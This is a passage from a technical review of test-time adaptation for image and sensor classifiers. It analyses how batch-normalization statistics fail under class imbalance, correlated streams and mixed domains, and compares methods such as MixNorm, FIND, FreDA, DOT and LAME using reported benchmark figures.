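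$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}\left(\sum_k \pi_k^2-\frac{1}{K}\right)}$$

standard deviations. This leaves out sampling noise from within the classes.

| Batch | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 200 shuffled images, balanced classes | 0.07 $\eta$ |
| 64 shuffled images, balanced classes | 0.13 $\eta$ |
| 100 classes, rarest a tenth as common as the most common | 0.06 $\eta$ |
| 1,000 classes, rarest a thousandth as common | 0.05 $\eta$ |
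| 4 equally common classes out of 100 | 0.49 $\eta$ |
| 2 classes in proportions 9 to 1 | 0.80 $\eta$ |
| A single class | 1.00 $\eta$ |

(The three rows with unequal class shares assume a batch large enough to match those shares exactly.)

With 100 or 1,000 classes, even a steeply imbalanced batch draws from dozens or hundreds of classes, and the resulting error is no larger than what BN adapt already tolerates from the random draw of classes in a shuffled batch. With two classes, a 9-to-1 imbalance is nearly as bad as a batch of a single class. The finding that imbalance does little harm therefore holds for the benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, but it does not justify the same conclusion for a medical model that separates healthy from diseased patients.

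### Few images or few classes

In *Unraveling Batch Normalization*, Su and colleagues argue that small batches give poor statistics mainly because they lack class diversity. If so, skewed batches give poor statistics for the same reason. In their plots of one channel in the network's last batch-norm layer, the mean is stable for batches of 200 and becomes highly volatile as the batches shrink. Averaging over earlier batches stabilizes the mean and improves accuracy, which they credit to the greater variety of classes in the estimate.

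This comparison is inconclusive because averaging over earlier batches adds both more images and more classes. Reordering a stream is a better test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the shuffled and correlated streams contain the same images in batches of the same size, so the 37-point loss of accuracy must come from which images share a batch.

Their experiments also allow a rough comparison of the two effects. On shuffled CIFAR100-C, Tent still had an accuracy of 59.9% with batches of eight. Predictions were thus far more accurate with eight images, mostly from different classes, than with 128 images from a correlated stream under BN adapt. The comparison is uneven because Tent also takes gradient steps, although these gained only about four points over BN adapt on shuffled data.

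The claim of Su and colleagues is harder to defend in general for small shuffled batches. The random draw of classes causes only part of the noise in such a batch, and it is the main part only in channels where class accounts for most of the variation between images. In the other channels, the mean of a small batch would be noisy even if its classes were perfectly balanced.

### Why some channels and layers suffer more

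The error in the formula above is proportional to $\eta$. Class might account for 5% of the variance in a channel that responds to the overall brightness of an image. A batch of a single class then shifts the channel's mean by about 0.22 standard deviations. If class accounts for half the variance, as in the two-class example, the typical shift is 0.71 standard deviations.

These are averages over all the classes that a batch might consist of, and the shift in a single channel can vary widely from class to class. For example, a channel that detects bicycles, one of 100 classes, might have a mean of 1 for bicycles and 0 for every other class, with half of its variance coming from differences between classes. A batch of any other single class shifts the channel's mean by only 0.07 standard deviations, but a batch of bicycles shifts it by 7. After normalization with that batch's own mean, the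 average bicycle has the value 0 instead of the 7 it had in training, so the channel no longer detects bicycles.

The same reasoning suggests that later layers are more exposed. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colors and textures, which many classes share, whereas the last layers have to separate the classes well enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. So $\eta$ should tend to rise with depth, and the distortion passed on by earlier layers adds to this. Noise or a change in contrast, however, already alters the values in the first layer. Where this holds, re-estimating only the early layers' statistics would keep much of the benefit of BN adapt with a small part of its risk. The volatile channel that Su and colleagues plotted was in the last layer, which fits this expectation, but a single channel is weak evidence about how layers compare.

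### Recordings in their natural order

Artificial streams could exaggerate the problem because the experimenter decides how long a run of one class lasts, so Gong and colleagues also tested three kinds of recordings in their original order. On the driving dataset KITTI, they cropped each frame to its largest labelled object, added synthetic rain of 200 mm per hour, and classified the crops into nine classes with a ResNet-50. The error was 12.3% with source statistics, 35.4% with BN adapt, and 26.3% with ONDA. The network's error in dry conditions was 7.4%, so the rain had added only about five points, and re-estimating the statistics could recover little.

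The other two datasets contain sensor readings of daily activities. For HARTH, the researchers trained a small network on data from 15 people wearing accelerometers on their backs and tested it on data from seven others wearing them on their thighs. For ExtraSensory, they used phone sensor data, again training and testing on different people. BN adapt raised the average error from 62.6% to 68.6% on HARTH and from 50.2% to 56.0% on ExtraSensory.

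However, BN adapt helped the three HARTH users with the highest source errors, lowering their errors from 86.2% to 70.3%, from 74.8% to 64.9% and from 72.0% to 68.5%. For the other four, whose source errors were between 44.7% and 57.0%, the error rose to between 65.5% and 73.8%. BN adapt thus left all seven users with roughly the same high error, as it did across the corruptions of CIFAR10-C. Individual figures are uncertain because the source errors for some users varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points in one case. Results on ExtraSensory were similar, with lower errors for three of its seven users, all three of whom had source errors above 60%.

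Zhao and colleagues found the same on their stream of YouTube video segments, which is both correlated and imbalanced. A ResNet-18 was 74.0% accurate with source statistics and 51.4% accurate with BN adapt. But BN adapt raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 38.4% to 41.9% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R is also imbalanced, but it has no natural time order.

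## Batches that mix domains and streams that change domain

BN adapt gets the wrong statistics from a batch in which half the images are foggy and half are grainy, even if the classes are perfectly balanced. Batch normalization applies one mean and one variance per channel to the whole batch. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapt in the Wild* that such a pair describes a single distribution, so ideally each distribution would have its own.

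### One mean for two domains

In an invented example, two equally frequent domains have means 0 and 4 in some channel, each with variance 1. The pooled mean is 2 and the pooled variance is $1+4=5$. Normalizing with these gives the domains means of −0.89 and +0.89, each with variance 0.2, whereas separate statistics for each domain would give both mean 0 and variance 1. A larger batch wouldn't help, because 2 and 5 are already the exact values for the mixture.

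Suppose that half of the variance inside each domain comes from two equally common classes, with A's mean above the domain's mean and B's below it. Values are normally distributed within each class, and the later layers label an image A whenever its normalized value is positive. Normalizing each domain with its own statistics mislabels 16% of the images. With pooled statistics, the cutoff between labels falls at 2 on the original scale, above nearly all of one domain and below nearly all of the other, so the channel separates the domains instead of the classes and the error is 48%.

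If only a tenth of the images come from the domain with mean 4, the common domain's normalized mean is −0.26 and the rare domain's is 2.30, so the error is much larger for the rare domain.

Pooling can still be better than no adaptation. If the domain at 0 looks like the training data, source statistics leave the other at 4, while pooling brings it down to 0.89 but moves the first away from 0. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams*, found a similar trade-off when they mixed all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. BN adapt lowered a ResNet-50's error from 97.8% to 92.8% for Gaussian noise, but raised it from 41.3% to 48.0% for brightness.

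### What mixing costs

They also ran the same networks on one corruption at a time. These are average classification errors, with batches of 200 for the CIFAR sets and 64 for ImageNet-C:

| Dataset | Source statistics (%) | BN adapt, one corruption at a time (%) | BN adapt, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 43.5 | 20.4 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR100-C | 46.4 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.0 | 68.6 | 82.5 |

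Mixing costs BN adapt 10 to 14 points. On CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C that is practically everything it had gained.

Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery*, who report accuracy, got a similar result on ImageNet-C. BN adapt reached 28.0% with one corruption per batch and 18.7% with all 15 in each batch. When single-domain and mixed batches alternated, it reached 23.4%, exactly halfway, as one would expect of a method that carries nothing from one batch to the next. (The penalty belongs to batch statistics. Niu and colleagues found that networks with group or layer normalization were more stable on mixed corruptions.)

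How the damage grows with the number of domains is less clear. Jiang and colleagues tested BN adapt on CIFAR10-C with six corruptions mixed together and with all 15. It gained 11 points of accuracy over source statistics with six, and under 5 with 15. But the six were also harder, with a source accuracy of 46.6% against 57.4% for all 15, and BN adapt tends to gain more on harder corruptions anyway.

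Normalizing one domain with the statistics of another is even worse than pooling them. Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, trained ResNets on a sequence of labelled domains. After each domain, they adapted the network to an unlabelled stream from the next one, then tested it on every domain so far. Adaptation raised accuracy on the new domain from 30.4% to 56.4% but lowered it on the earlier domains from 50.6% to 39.3%. Accuracy on the domain learned just before fell by 27.5 points. When each test batch held a single domain and supplied its own statistics, that loss shrank to 0.6 points, which suggests that the statistics caused most of the loss and the changed weights little of it. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, but the 0.6 comes from only two adaptation methods, while the 27.5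 is a median over as many as 18.

### After a sudden change of domain

Now suppose the two domains in the example arrive one after the other, and the model uses running statistics with $m=0.1$. The running mean starts at 0, and the new domain's mean is 4. The first batch moves the running mean 10% of the way to the new value. Moving it 90% of the way takes 22 batches, or about 1,400 images at 64 per batch.

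In the meantime, the input to the later layers depends on how the method updates the variance. The usual update averages the batch variances, which stay at 1, while the corrected update also adds the spread between batch means.

| Batches since the change | Gap covered | New domain's normalized mean, usual update | Same, corrected update | Normalized standard deviation, corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
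| 1 | 10% | 3.60 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.36 | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The usual update keeps the features at the right scale but far from zero. The corrected update brings them closer to zero but shrinks their spread to about half of what it should be, because its running statistics describe a mixture of the two domains. After seven batches, the old and new domains have about equal weight in the average, and these statistics nearly match the pooled statistics from the mixed batch above.

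BN adapt has no such lag. If each batch contains only one domain, the first batch of the new domain already supplies the right statistics. BN adapt would therefore still do well if the domain changed with every batch, while a running average with a small momentum would stay near the pooled values for the whole stream.

### The conflict over memory length

So a domain change calls for a short memory, but runs of a single class call for a long one, and a running average has one momentum for both. How bad is the conflict? In the earlier two-class channel, where A has mean +1 and B has mean −1, let runs of $L$ batches of A alternate with equal runs of B. The running mean then swings between $-s$ and $+s$, with

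$$s=\frac{1-(1-m)^L}{1+(1-m)^L}.$$

For runs of ten batches, limiting the swing to $s=0.1$ requires a momentum of about 0.02. At this momentum, the running statistics take 115 batches, or about 7,400 images, to cover 90% of the gap after a domain change. This is about three quarters of the length of each corruption in the standard CIFAR10-C sequence.

Shorter runs allow a larger momentum, but the time to cover 90% of the gap is still about 11.5 times the length of a run, because both times scale with $1/|\ln(1-m)|$. Accepting twice the swing, $s=0.2$, only lowers the ratio to 5.7. A single momentum can therefore serve both purposes only if domains last much longer than runs of a class. This condition fails when a car drives through a tunnel in traffic, because the light changes while the same few vehicles stay in view.

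No momentum value is right for a batch that mixes domains, because even a perfect average over the stream pools the domains' statistics. The remaining option is to use different statistics for different images in the same batch.

### MixNorm: a blend for each image

An early attempt came from Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*. Their method forms no groups. It replaces every batch-norm layer in the network with one that computes a separate mean for each image $i$,

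$$\mu_i=(1-w)\,\mu_{\text{global}}+w\,\mu_{\text{local},i},$$

and a separate variance in the same way. The global part starts from the source statistics and moves toward each new image, usually at a rate of 0.001 per image, which over a batch of 64 amounts to $m\approx0.06$. The local part comes from the image's own feature map and that of one randomly cropped and flipped copy. The weight $w$ lies between 0.01 and 0.2 in the corruption tests.

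These are errors for the version without gradient steps, compared with Tent at its largest batch size:

| Stream | Tent (%) | MixNorm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, one corruption at a time | 18.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR10-C, mixed | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 62.7 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed | 86.1 | 78.9 |

With large batches, MixNorm performs better only on the mixed streams, and by just one point on CIFAR10-C. On mixed ImageNet-C, its error is only about three points below the 82.0% that Su and colleagues report for an unadapted ResNet-50. The advantage is much clearer with tiny batches. With batches of one image on mixed CIFAR10-C, Tent's error was 89.7% and MixNorm's was 31.9%.

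In an ablation on mixed CIFAR10-C, source statistics gave an error of 50.5%. The moving global average alone lowered it to 38.5%, and adding statistics specific to each image (the local part, with $w=0.2$) lowered it to 32.0%. The global average therefore accounted for 12 points of the 18.5-point reduction.

The settings are also relevant to the conflict over memory. For ImageNet-C, Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 with one corruption at a time, but 0.000001 on the mixed stream. At the lower rate, the source statistics still have 95% of the weight in the global part after all 50,000 images, so the method hardly used the stream's history. That makes sense if no average suits all 15 domains. But the difference between the rates is odd, because they describe choosing the settings on Gaussian noise alone.

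MixNorm does not group images, so it cannot treat images of one class as a domain. But an image's own statistics reflect its class as well as its corruption, and with $w=0.2$ the layer subtracts about a fifth of the class's contribution to the channel mean. Local statistics alone gave an error of 68.7%, far worse than no adaptation, so the small weight is essential.

### FIND: groups of similar features

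FIND, the method of Jiang and colleagues, looks for domains inside each batch. At every batch-norm layer, it goes through these steps:

1. Average each image's feature map over all positions, which gives one number per channel.
2. Compare these lists of numbers by cosine similarity and find each image's nearest neighbour in the batch.
3. Link two images if one is the other's nearest neighbour or if both have the same one. Each connected set of images becomes a group.
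4. Normalize each group with a blend of 80% source statistics and 20% group statistics.

The method does not set the number of groups in advance, and it can put an image in different groups in different layers. It takes no gradient step. A faster variant, FIND\*, scores the layers on the first ten batches and stops grouping in layers whose batch statistics are close to the source statistics. Those layers blend the source statistics with statistics from the whole batch.

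With all 15 corruptions in every batch of 64, a ResNet-50 had these accuracies:

| Dataset | Source statistics (%) | BN adapt (%) | FIND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 57.4 | 62.0 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR100-C | 28.6 | 32.1 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 25.6 | 18.7 | 29.2 |

On average, FIND was 7 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method. (The abstract's "30% accuracy improvement" is not a difference in percentage points.) FIND's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 31.8% with one corruption per batch. Mixing corruptions within a batch lowered it by 2.6 points, compared with 9.3 points for BN adapt.

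Part of this robustness must come from the heavy weight on the source statistics, which limits both the harm from a bad group and the size of the correction. Each layer removes only a fifth of a shift in the mean, although a ResNet-50 has about fifty such layers in a row. The grouping still matters, since accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points when FIND\* switched it off in more layers but kept the blend. Replacing the neighbour rule with K-means or one of six other clustering algorithms gave accuracies of 24.7% to 26.7% on mixed ImageNet-C, about the same as no adaptation.

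Are the groups really domains? Jiang and colleagues counted them in batches with 15 domains and 10 classes. The early layers had slightly more than 15 groups and the middle layers almost exactly 15, which they take as a sign that the groups follow the domains. But the neighbour rule would produce about as many groups from pure noise. Barring ties, each group contains exactly one pair of images that are each other's nearest neighbours. If all the similarities in a batch of $n$ images were independent random numbers, a given pair would be mutual neighbours with probability $1/(2n-3)$, and the expected number of groups would be

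$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2n-3}\approx16.1\quad\text{for } n=64.$$

A count of 15 is therefore weak evidence. Comparing the members of each group with the known corruption labels would settle the matter.

In the deep layers, the number of groups fell to about 10, the number of classes. If those groups are classes, FIND repeats the error of a single-class batch there and subtracts evidence that the last layers need, though the blend limits the loss to a fifth. Results on skewed streams are consistent with a real but limited risk. With a random number of domains per batch, adding a strong class skew ($\delta=0.005$) lowered FIND's accuracy on CIFAR10-C from 73.1% to 69.4%, while BN adapt fell from 67.8% to 54.4%. On CIFAR100-C, FIND fell further, from 42.6% to 35.2%, but still less than BN adapt, which fell from 39.2% to 29.8%.

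### FreDA: groups of similar texture

Su and colleagues group the images before feeding them to the network. Their method, FreDA, uses a Fourier transform to split each image into coarse and fine patterns and keeps only the strength of the fine ones, which noise increases and blur reduces. K-means clustering on the latest 512 images then assigns each new image to one of four groups.

Each group has its own copy of the network, so every batch-norm layer keeps separate statistics for each group. To avoid estimating them from only a quarter of a batch, each copy also reuses recent images from its group. The copies then take gradient steps as in Tent, but only on selected images with confident predictions, and with an added penalty when a small perturbation of the image's spectrum changes the prediction. The method averages the parameters of the four copies every ten batches.

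One of their tests isolates the statistics. Computing BN adapt's statistics per group lowered its error on mixed streams from 33.8% to 28.5% on CIFAR10-C, from 45.8% to 43.2% on CIFAR100-C and from 82.5% to 77.6% on ImageNet-C. Set against the cost of mixing in the table of errors above, this recovers about 40%, 25% and 35% of the loss. The full method reached 22.9%, 34.7% and 67.2%. (UnMix-TNS, designed for correlated labels, had an error of 39.8% on the mixed CIFAR10-C stream, worse than BN adapt.)

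Removing the groups raised FreDA's error on CIFAR100-C only from 34.7% to 36.2%, while removing the perturbed copies raised it to 54.2%. Much of FreDA's gain therefore comes from the learning rather than the separate statistics. FreDA also helped a vision transformer with layer normalization, which has no batch statistics to separate.

With only four groups for 15 corruptions, each group presumably covers a family of similar corruptions, such as noise or blur. The error on CIFAR10-C stayed between 22.9% and 23.2% with two, four or eight groups, but rose to 24.7% with 16.

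Texture also depends on content. An airplane against a clear sky has less fine detail than a frog among leaves, so some classes could end up in the same group. Su and colleagues do not report which classes the groups contain, but they also tested one corruption at a time. Three batches after each change, all 512 stored images come from the same corruption, and the groups can differ only in content. FreDA's error on CIFAR10-C in this test was 19.5%, slightly better than BN adapt's 20.4%, though the best method reached 16.5%. This suggests that grouping by content did no great harm, or that the gradient steps made up for it.

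Grouping images by class instead of domain would matter most with only two classes, as in Camelyon17, a set of tumour and normal tissue images from five hospitals. FreDA's error there was 27.9%, 5.9 points below the next best method, which would be surprising if its groups mostly separated tumour from normal tissue.

### Domains recorded in advance

Both FIND and FreDA have to discover the domains in unlabelled, mixed data. Li Combeau and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each domain first appears on its own, as when a new camera comes into service. During that period, their method, DOSE, records the typical channel means and variances of the domain's images, in the pixels and after the first block of a frozen copy of the network. For each later image, DOSE computes the probability that it comes from the newest domain and scales the adaptation by that probability.

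In their test, this kept nearly all of the benefit on the new domain, with 55.1% accuracy compared with 56.4% when every image received the full adaptation. Accuracy on the earlier domains was 58.6% instead of 39.3%, and the loss on the domain learned just before shrank from 27.5 points to 0.5. An unusual image may still match the wrong domain, but a class cannot become a domain of its own, because the list of domains is fixed before the mixed images arrive. However, the method requires someone to know when each new domain begins, and a stream that is mixed from the start has no such point.

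## How statistic errors and pseudo-label errors feed each other

If a network's weights stay fixed, a bad mean or variance harms only the predictions made with it. But Tent and pseudo-label training adjust the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to fit those predictions. The adjusted parameters then change the features in later layers, from which the next statistics are computed.

### One turn of the loop

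Suppose that a network running Tent receives a batch made up mostly of cars.

1. Each batch-norm layer subtracts a mean that contains much of the evidence for cars.
2. The shifted features reach the classifier, and its predictions lean toward some classes, which need not include cars.
3. A gradient step changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that the same predictions become more confident.
4. On the next batch, every later layer receives features that the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have altered, and computes its mean and variance from them.

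Whether the lean grows depends on how confident the predictions are. With two classes, let $z$ be the log-odds of A, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is its predicted probability. The entropy then has the slope

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p\,(1-p),$$

and a step that lowers entropy pushes $z$ away from zero, toward A for some images and toward B for others. All images share the same $\beta$, so these pushes compete. They are strongest at $z\approx1.54$, where the model is 82% confident. If most predictions are less confident than that, a slight lean toward A strengthens the pushes toward A and weakens those toward B, so the lean grows. If most are more confident, the lean shrinks.

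Skewed statistics move images into the unstable range. After a batch of only A subtracts its own mean, the average image sits on the boundary between the classes, where the model is 50% confident. Small asymmetries decide which way it tips from there, and the model could just as well start to label the A images B. (Pseudo-label training pushes with a strength of $1-p$ toward the predicted class, which is also large near the boundary.)

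Batch statistics dampen the loop somewhat. If a new $\beta$ only added a constant to the input of the next batch-norm layer, that layer would subtract it. The change persists because networks usually set negative values to zero between layers, so a larger $\beta$ lets more of the signal through. A shift from the last batch-norm layer reaches the classifier because no later layer normalizes it.

### A boundary pushed past an unseen class

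*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with red and green samples. The first two batches contain only red samples, and lowering the entropy of the model's predictions on them pushes the decision boundary away from them. When green samples arrive in the third batch, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model labels them red. Tent keeps the classifier fixed and moves the features through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the effect is the same.

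Monitoring entropy does not reveal this problem. Boudiaf and colleagues minimized entropy on a stream sorted by class, using three learning rates, and could not tell from the entropy curves alone whether adaptation was helping. Accuracy, which requires labels, showed that the model was collapsing at two of the three rates. A model that assigns every image to one class with certainty has zero entropy, the lowest value Tent's loss can take. It also has little chance of recovering, because at 99.9% confidence the push in the formula above is already only about a thirtieth of its maximum.

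*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) proposes a different warning sign, the effective number of classes among recent pseudo-labels. In their tests, this number shrank as errors accumulated, gradually even on a balanced stream and rapidly before a collapse. The sign is ambiguous on a correlated stream, because a model should predict few classes when its camera records only cars for ten minutes.

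A network can also over-predict one class before adaptation begins. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital and applied it to images from others. At one of these other hospitals, 49.6% of the images were normal, but the unadapted network labelled 85.0% of all the images there as normal. After entropy minimization, it labelled every image normal. A second network, trained on ImageNet, labelled 25.5% of the images in ImageNet-C fog as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, although the true share was 0.2%.

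Nielen and colleagues conclude that this initial bias is the root cause of collapse. They show few cases, and those with a strong bias also had a severe shift, so it is hard to separate the two. At another hospital, entropy minimization lowered the share labelled normal from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. A moderate bias can therefore correct itself, as the two-class formula suggests. Both networks used group normalization, so predictions and gradient steps can form a feedback loop without batch statistics.

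### When predicted labels choose the samples

Some methods, such as NOTE (Gong et al.), compute their statistics from a memory of images balanced by predicted class. A wrong pseudo-label then changes which images enter the estimate, even without a gradient step.

In the earlier two-class channel, the class means are +1 and −1. The memory holds equal numbers of images predicted as A and as B, and the model labels an image A if its value exceeds the memory's mean. If that mean starts off wrong by 0.5 and the stream is balanced, its error falls to 0.28 once the memory has refilled with newly labelled images, and it keeps shrinking with each refill.

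In a long run of only A, however, the model at first mislabels 16% of the images as B, and these gradually take the places reserved for B. The memory's mean moves from 0 to 0.38 after one full refill, 0.61 after two and 0.75 after three. It approaches 1, where the model labels half of all A images as B. Balancing by predicted label therefore slows the drift in a run of one class but does not stop it, unless the memory keeps its older images. NOTE's sampling rule does this to some extent, and its memory gave nearly the same error on correlated streams as on shuffled ones.

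### How long each error lasts

When a run of cars ends, BN adapt recovers with the next balanced batch because it discards the old mean. The error in running statistics fades gradually, with 12% left after 20 batches at $m=0.1$ and 82% at $m=0.01$. Changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ remain until later gradient steps reverse them or someone resets the model.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared BN adapt and Tent on a stream of six CIFAR10-C corruptions without resetting the network. Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. BN adapt had an accuracy of 72.46% both times, while Tent's rose from 74.37% to 76.37%. For motion blur, BN adapt's accuracy was again unchanged, and Tent's rose by 0.15 points. The stream had no deliberate class skew, and Tent's lasting changes were useful here.

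Amar and Lindenbaum built a stream from ImageNet-C in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied 84% of the images, with different classes dominating each corruption. They adapted a vision transformer by training it on pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of itself. At the fastest of three adaptation speeds, the model collapsed in two of three runs and did not recover on the clean images that followed the stream. Error on those images averaged 76.4%, compared with 17.4% at the slowest speed.

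### How much each part contributes

On correlated CIFAR10-C, Gong and colleagues measured errors of 73.4% for BN adapt, 75.4% for pseudo-label training and 76.4% for Tent, compared with 42.3% for the unadapted network. On correlated CIFAR100-C, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracies of 27.3% for BN adapt and 23.7% for Tent. In both cases, most of the loss in accuracy is already present with BN adapt, which takes no gradient steps. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues, who attribute failures on such streams mainly to normalization.

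But the gap between BN adapt and Tent shows only the net effect of Tent's gradient steps, which help the network fit the corruption but also strengthen any bias in its predictions, so it doesn't measure feedback by itself. On shuffled CIFAR10-C, these steps lower the error from 21.6% to 18.8%. On the correlated stream, that benefit disappears and the steps add three points of error, though Tent's results there had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs. Averaging over the whole stream also hides whether errors grew over time, as they would in a runaway feedback loop.

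Gradient steps can raise or lower accuracy, and their effect changes steadily with the strength of the correlation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Zhao and colleagues added gradient steps to BN adapt. Ent-W is a variant of Tent that discards uncertain images and gives extra weight to the most confident ones.

| Stream | Tent, CIFAR100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | Ent-W, ImageNet-C |
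|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | +4.1 | +11.2 | +12.8 |
| $\delta=1$ | +1.6 | +4.2 | −4.4 |
| $\delta=0.5$ | +0.7 | +2.9 | −6.2 |
| $\delta=0.1$ | −1.5 | 0.0 | −8.0 |
| $\delta=0.01$ | – | −0.8 | −5.4 |

Tent's steps still help under mild correlation, even though the statistics are already poor. Ent-W gains the most on the shuffled stream but lowers accuracy substantially on all the others, from 6.8% to 1.4% at $\delta=0.01$. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) points out that selecting images by confidence can admit predictions that are confident but wrong, and skewed statistics presumably produce many of these.

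To isolate the gradient steps, one has to repair the statistics and leave the steps in place. Zhao and colleagues did this on CIFAR100-C. (With Tent they used batch renormalization, which applies running statistics in a form compatible with gradient steps, because plain running statistics wrecked the model.) These are their accuracies:

| Statistics | Gradient steps | Shuffled (%) | Correlated (%) |
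|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | None | 64.3 | 27.3 |
| Batch | Tent | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| Running | None | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Running | Tent | 68.8 | 64.1 |

With running statistics, the gradient steps add 4.0 points on the shuffled stream but only 0.6 on the correlated one, a drop of 3.4. With batch statistics, they add 4.2 points on the shuffled stream and subtract 3.6 on the correlated one, a drop of 7.8. The difference between the two drops, about four points, roughly measures how much worse bad statistics make the gradient steps. It is much smaller than the 37 points that BN adapt loses without any gradient steps.

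This covers only how the statistics affect the parameters. To measure the reverse effect, one would run the same stream twice, once with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ frozen and once with Tent updating them, and record how far the statistics are from the reference in each run. Accuracy alone cannot show this effect. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tests freezing the statistics at their source values in the copy of the network that supplies the pseudo-labels. Adapting the statistics worked better overall, but source statistics also leave the corruption uncorrected, so this test cannot isolate feedback either.

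Whether statistics cause most of the loss depends on the model and its settings. Boudiaf and colleagues tested two versions of the same ResNet-50, from different providers, and averaged accuracy over seven test scenarios, three of them non-i.i.d. For the version they had used to choose Tent's settings, accuracy was 52.1% without adaptation, 49.3% with re-estimated statistics and 49.7% with Tent. For the other version, the figures were 53.4%, 50.4% and 28.5%. Re-estimation lowered accuracy by about three points for both networks. Tent's gradient steps then made little difference for the first network but lowered accuracy by a further 22 points for the second. In the validation scenarios, Tent with settings chosen for one scenario could score as much as 66 points below the unadapted model in another.

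Results are also mixed on recordings kept in their natural order. Gong and colleagues found that Tent's steps raised the error on the driving dataset KITTI from 35.4% with BN adapt to 39.6%. The steps lowered the error on the accelerometer data in HARTH from 68.6% to 64.1% and made no difference on the phone data in ExtraSensory.

### Uneven predictions and class re-weighting

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the network predicted each class on CIFAR100-C with Gaussian noise. Perfect predictions would give every class a count of 100. On clean images, the unadapted network's counts had a range (largest minus smallest) of 46.

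| Method | Range, shuffled | Accuracy, shuffled (%) | Range, correlated | Accuracy, correlated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 956 | 27.0 | 956 | 27.0 |
| Running statistics | 122 | 58.0 | 130 | 56.7 |
| Running statistics and Tent | 270 | 62.2 | 469 | 57.1 |
| The same with re-weighting | 122 | 63.9 | 165 | 60.4 |

A range of 956 means that at least one class received more than nine times its share of predictions. Better statistics remove most of this imbalance. Adding Tent raises accuracy on the shuffled stream from 58.0% to 62.2% but widens the range from 122 to 270. On the correlated stream, it widens the range to 469 and raises accuracy by only 0.4 points.

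Zhao and colleagues explain that the entropy loss emphasizes low-entropy images, and that some classes have lower entropy than others because of how the network was trained. They describe a "vicious circle" of skewed optimization and imbalanced predictions. The counts show that gradient steps make predictions less even. But the counts are totals over a whole test set and do not show the imbalance growing from batch to batch, so the vicious circle is an inference.

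To counter it, they give images from frequently predicted classes less weight in the loss. Their method, DOT, keeps a running estimate $f_k$ of how often the network predicts class $k$, starting from equal frequencies. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give each image the weight $1/(f_k+\epsilon)$, where $k$ is its predicted class.
2. Rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the batch.
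3. Take the gradient step on the weighted loss.
4. Move $f$ a small way toward the average predicted probabilities in the batch.

If the network has recently predicted cars 90% of the time and pedestrians 10%, an image labeled "pedestrian" counts nine times as much as one labeled "car". In a batch with the same proportions, both classes have equal total weight. The range in the table falls back to 122 on the shuffled stream, and accuracy rises on both streams.

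DOT has no effect, though, on a batch in which every image has the same predicted class, because the rescaling sets all the weights to 1, however common the class has been. Nielen and colleagues use a similar weighting in their own method but do not rescale within the batch, so a long run of one predicted class reduces the overall loss.

Re-weighting cannot replace good statistics. On an ImageNet-C stream that was both correlated and imbalanced, Tent had an accuracy of 22.5%. Re-weighting alone raised it to 24.8%, better statistics alone to 39.6%, and both together to 41.9%. The two gains add up exactly. If the two kinds of error mainly sustained each other, breaking either link should recover much of the loss, and re-weighting alone recovers very little. (It weakens the skew in the gradient steps without removing it, so some feedback could remain.)

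A more forceful approach is to require predictions to be spread evenly over the classes. Zhao and colleagues tested a penalty for uneven predictions on ImageNet-C, on top of Ent-W and the improved statistics. At its stronger setting, accuracy was 48.9% on the shuffled stream but 27.7% on the correlated one, where evenly spread predictions are wrong during a run of images from one class, such as cars. DOT reached 49.9% on the shuffled stream and 47.4% on the correlated one.

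Amar and Lindenbaum apply the requirement to a window of recent predictions (1,024 for ImageNet-C), so individual batches can be uneven. Their method rescales the pseudo-labels until each class has about the same total over the window, then trains on the rescaled labels from the current batch. On the skewed stream that caused two of three runs to collapse, this kept all three stable and lowered the average error from 86.8% to 48.1%. Because the method changed only the labels used for training, this is good evidence that the narrowing of pseudo-labels helps cause collapse. At the slowest adaptation speed, where the model was already stable, the error rose slightly, from 47.5% to 49.1%.

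### Correcting only the outputs

LAME, the method that Boudiaf and colleagues propose, avoids the loop by leaving the network unchanged. It takes the network's predicted probabilities $q_{ik}$ for image $i$ and class $k$ and replaces them with corrected probabilities $a_{ik}$, which minimize

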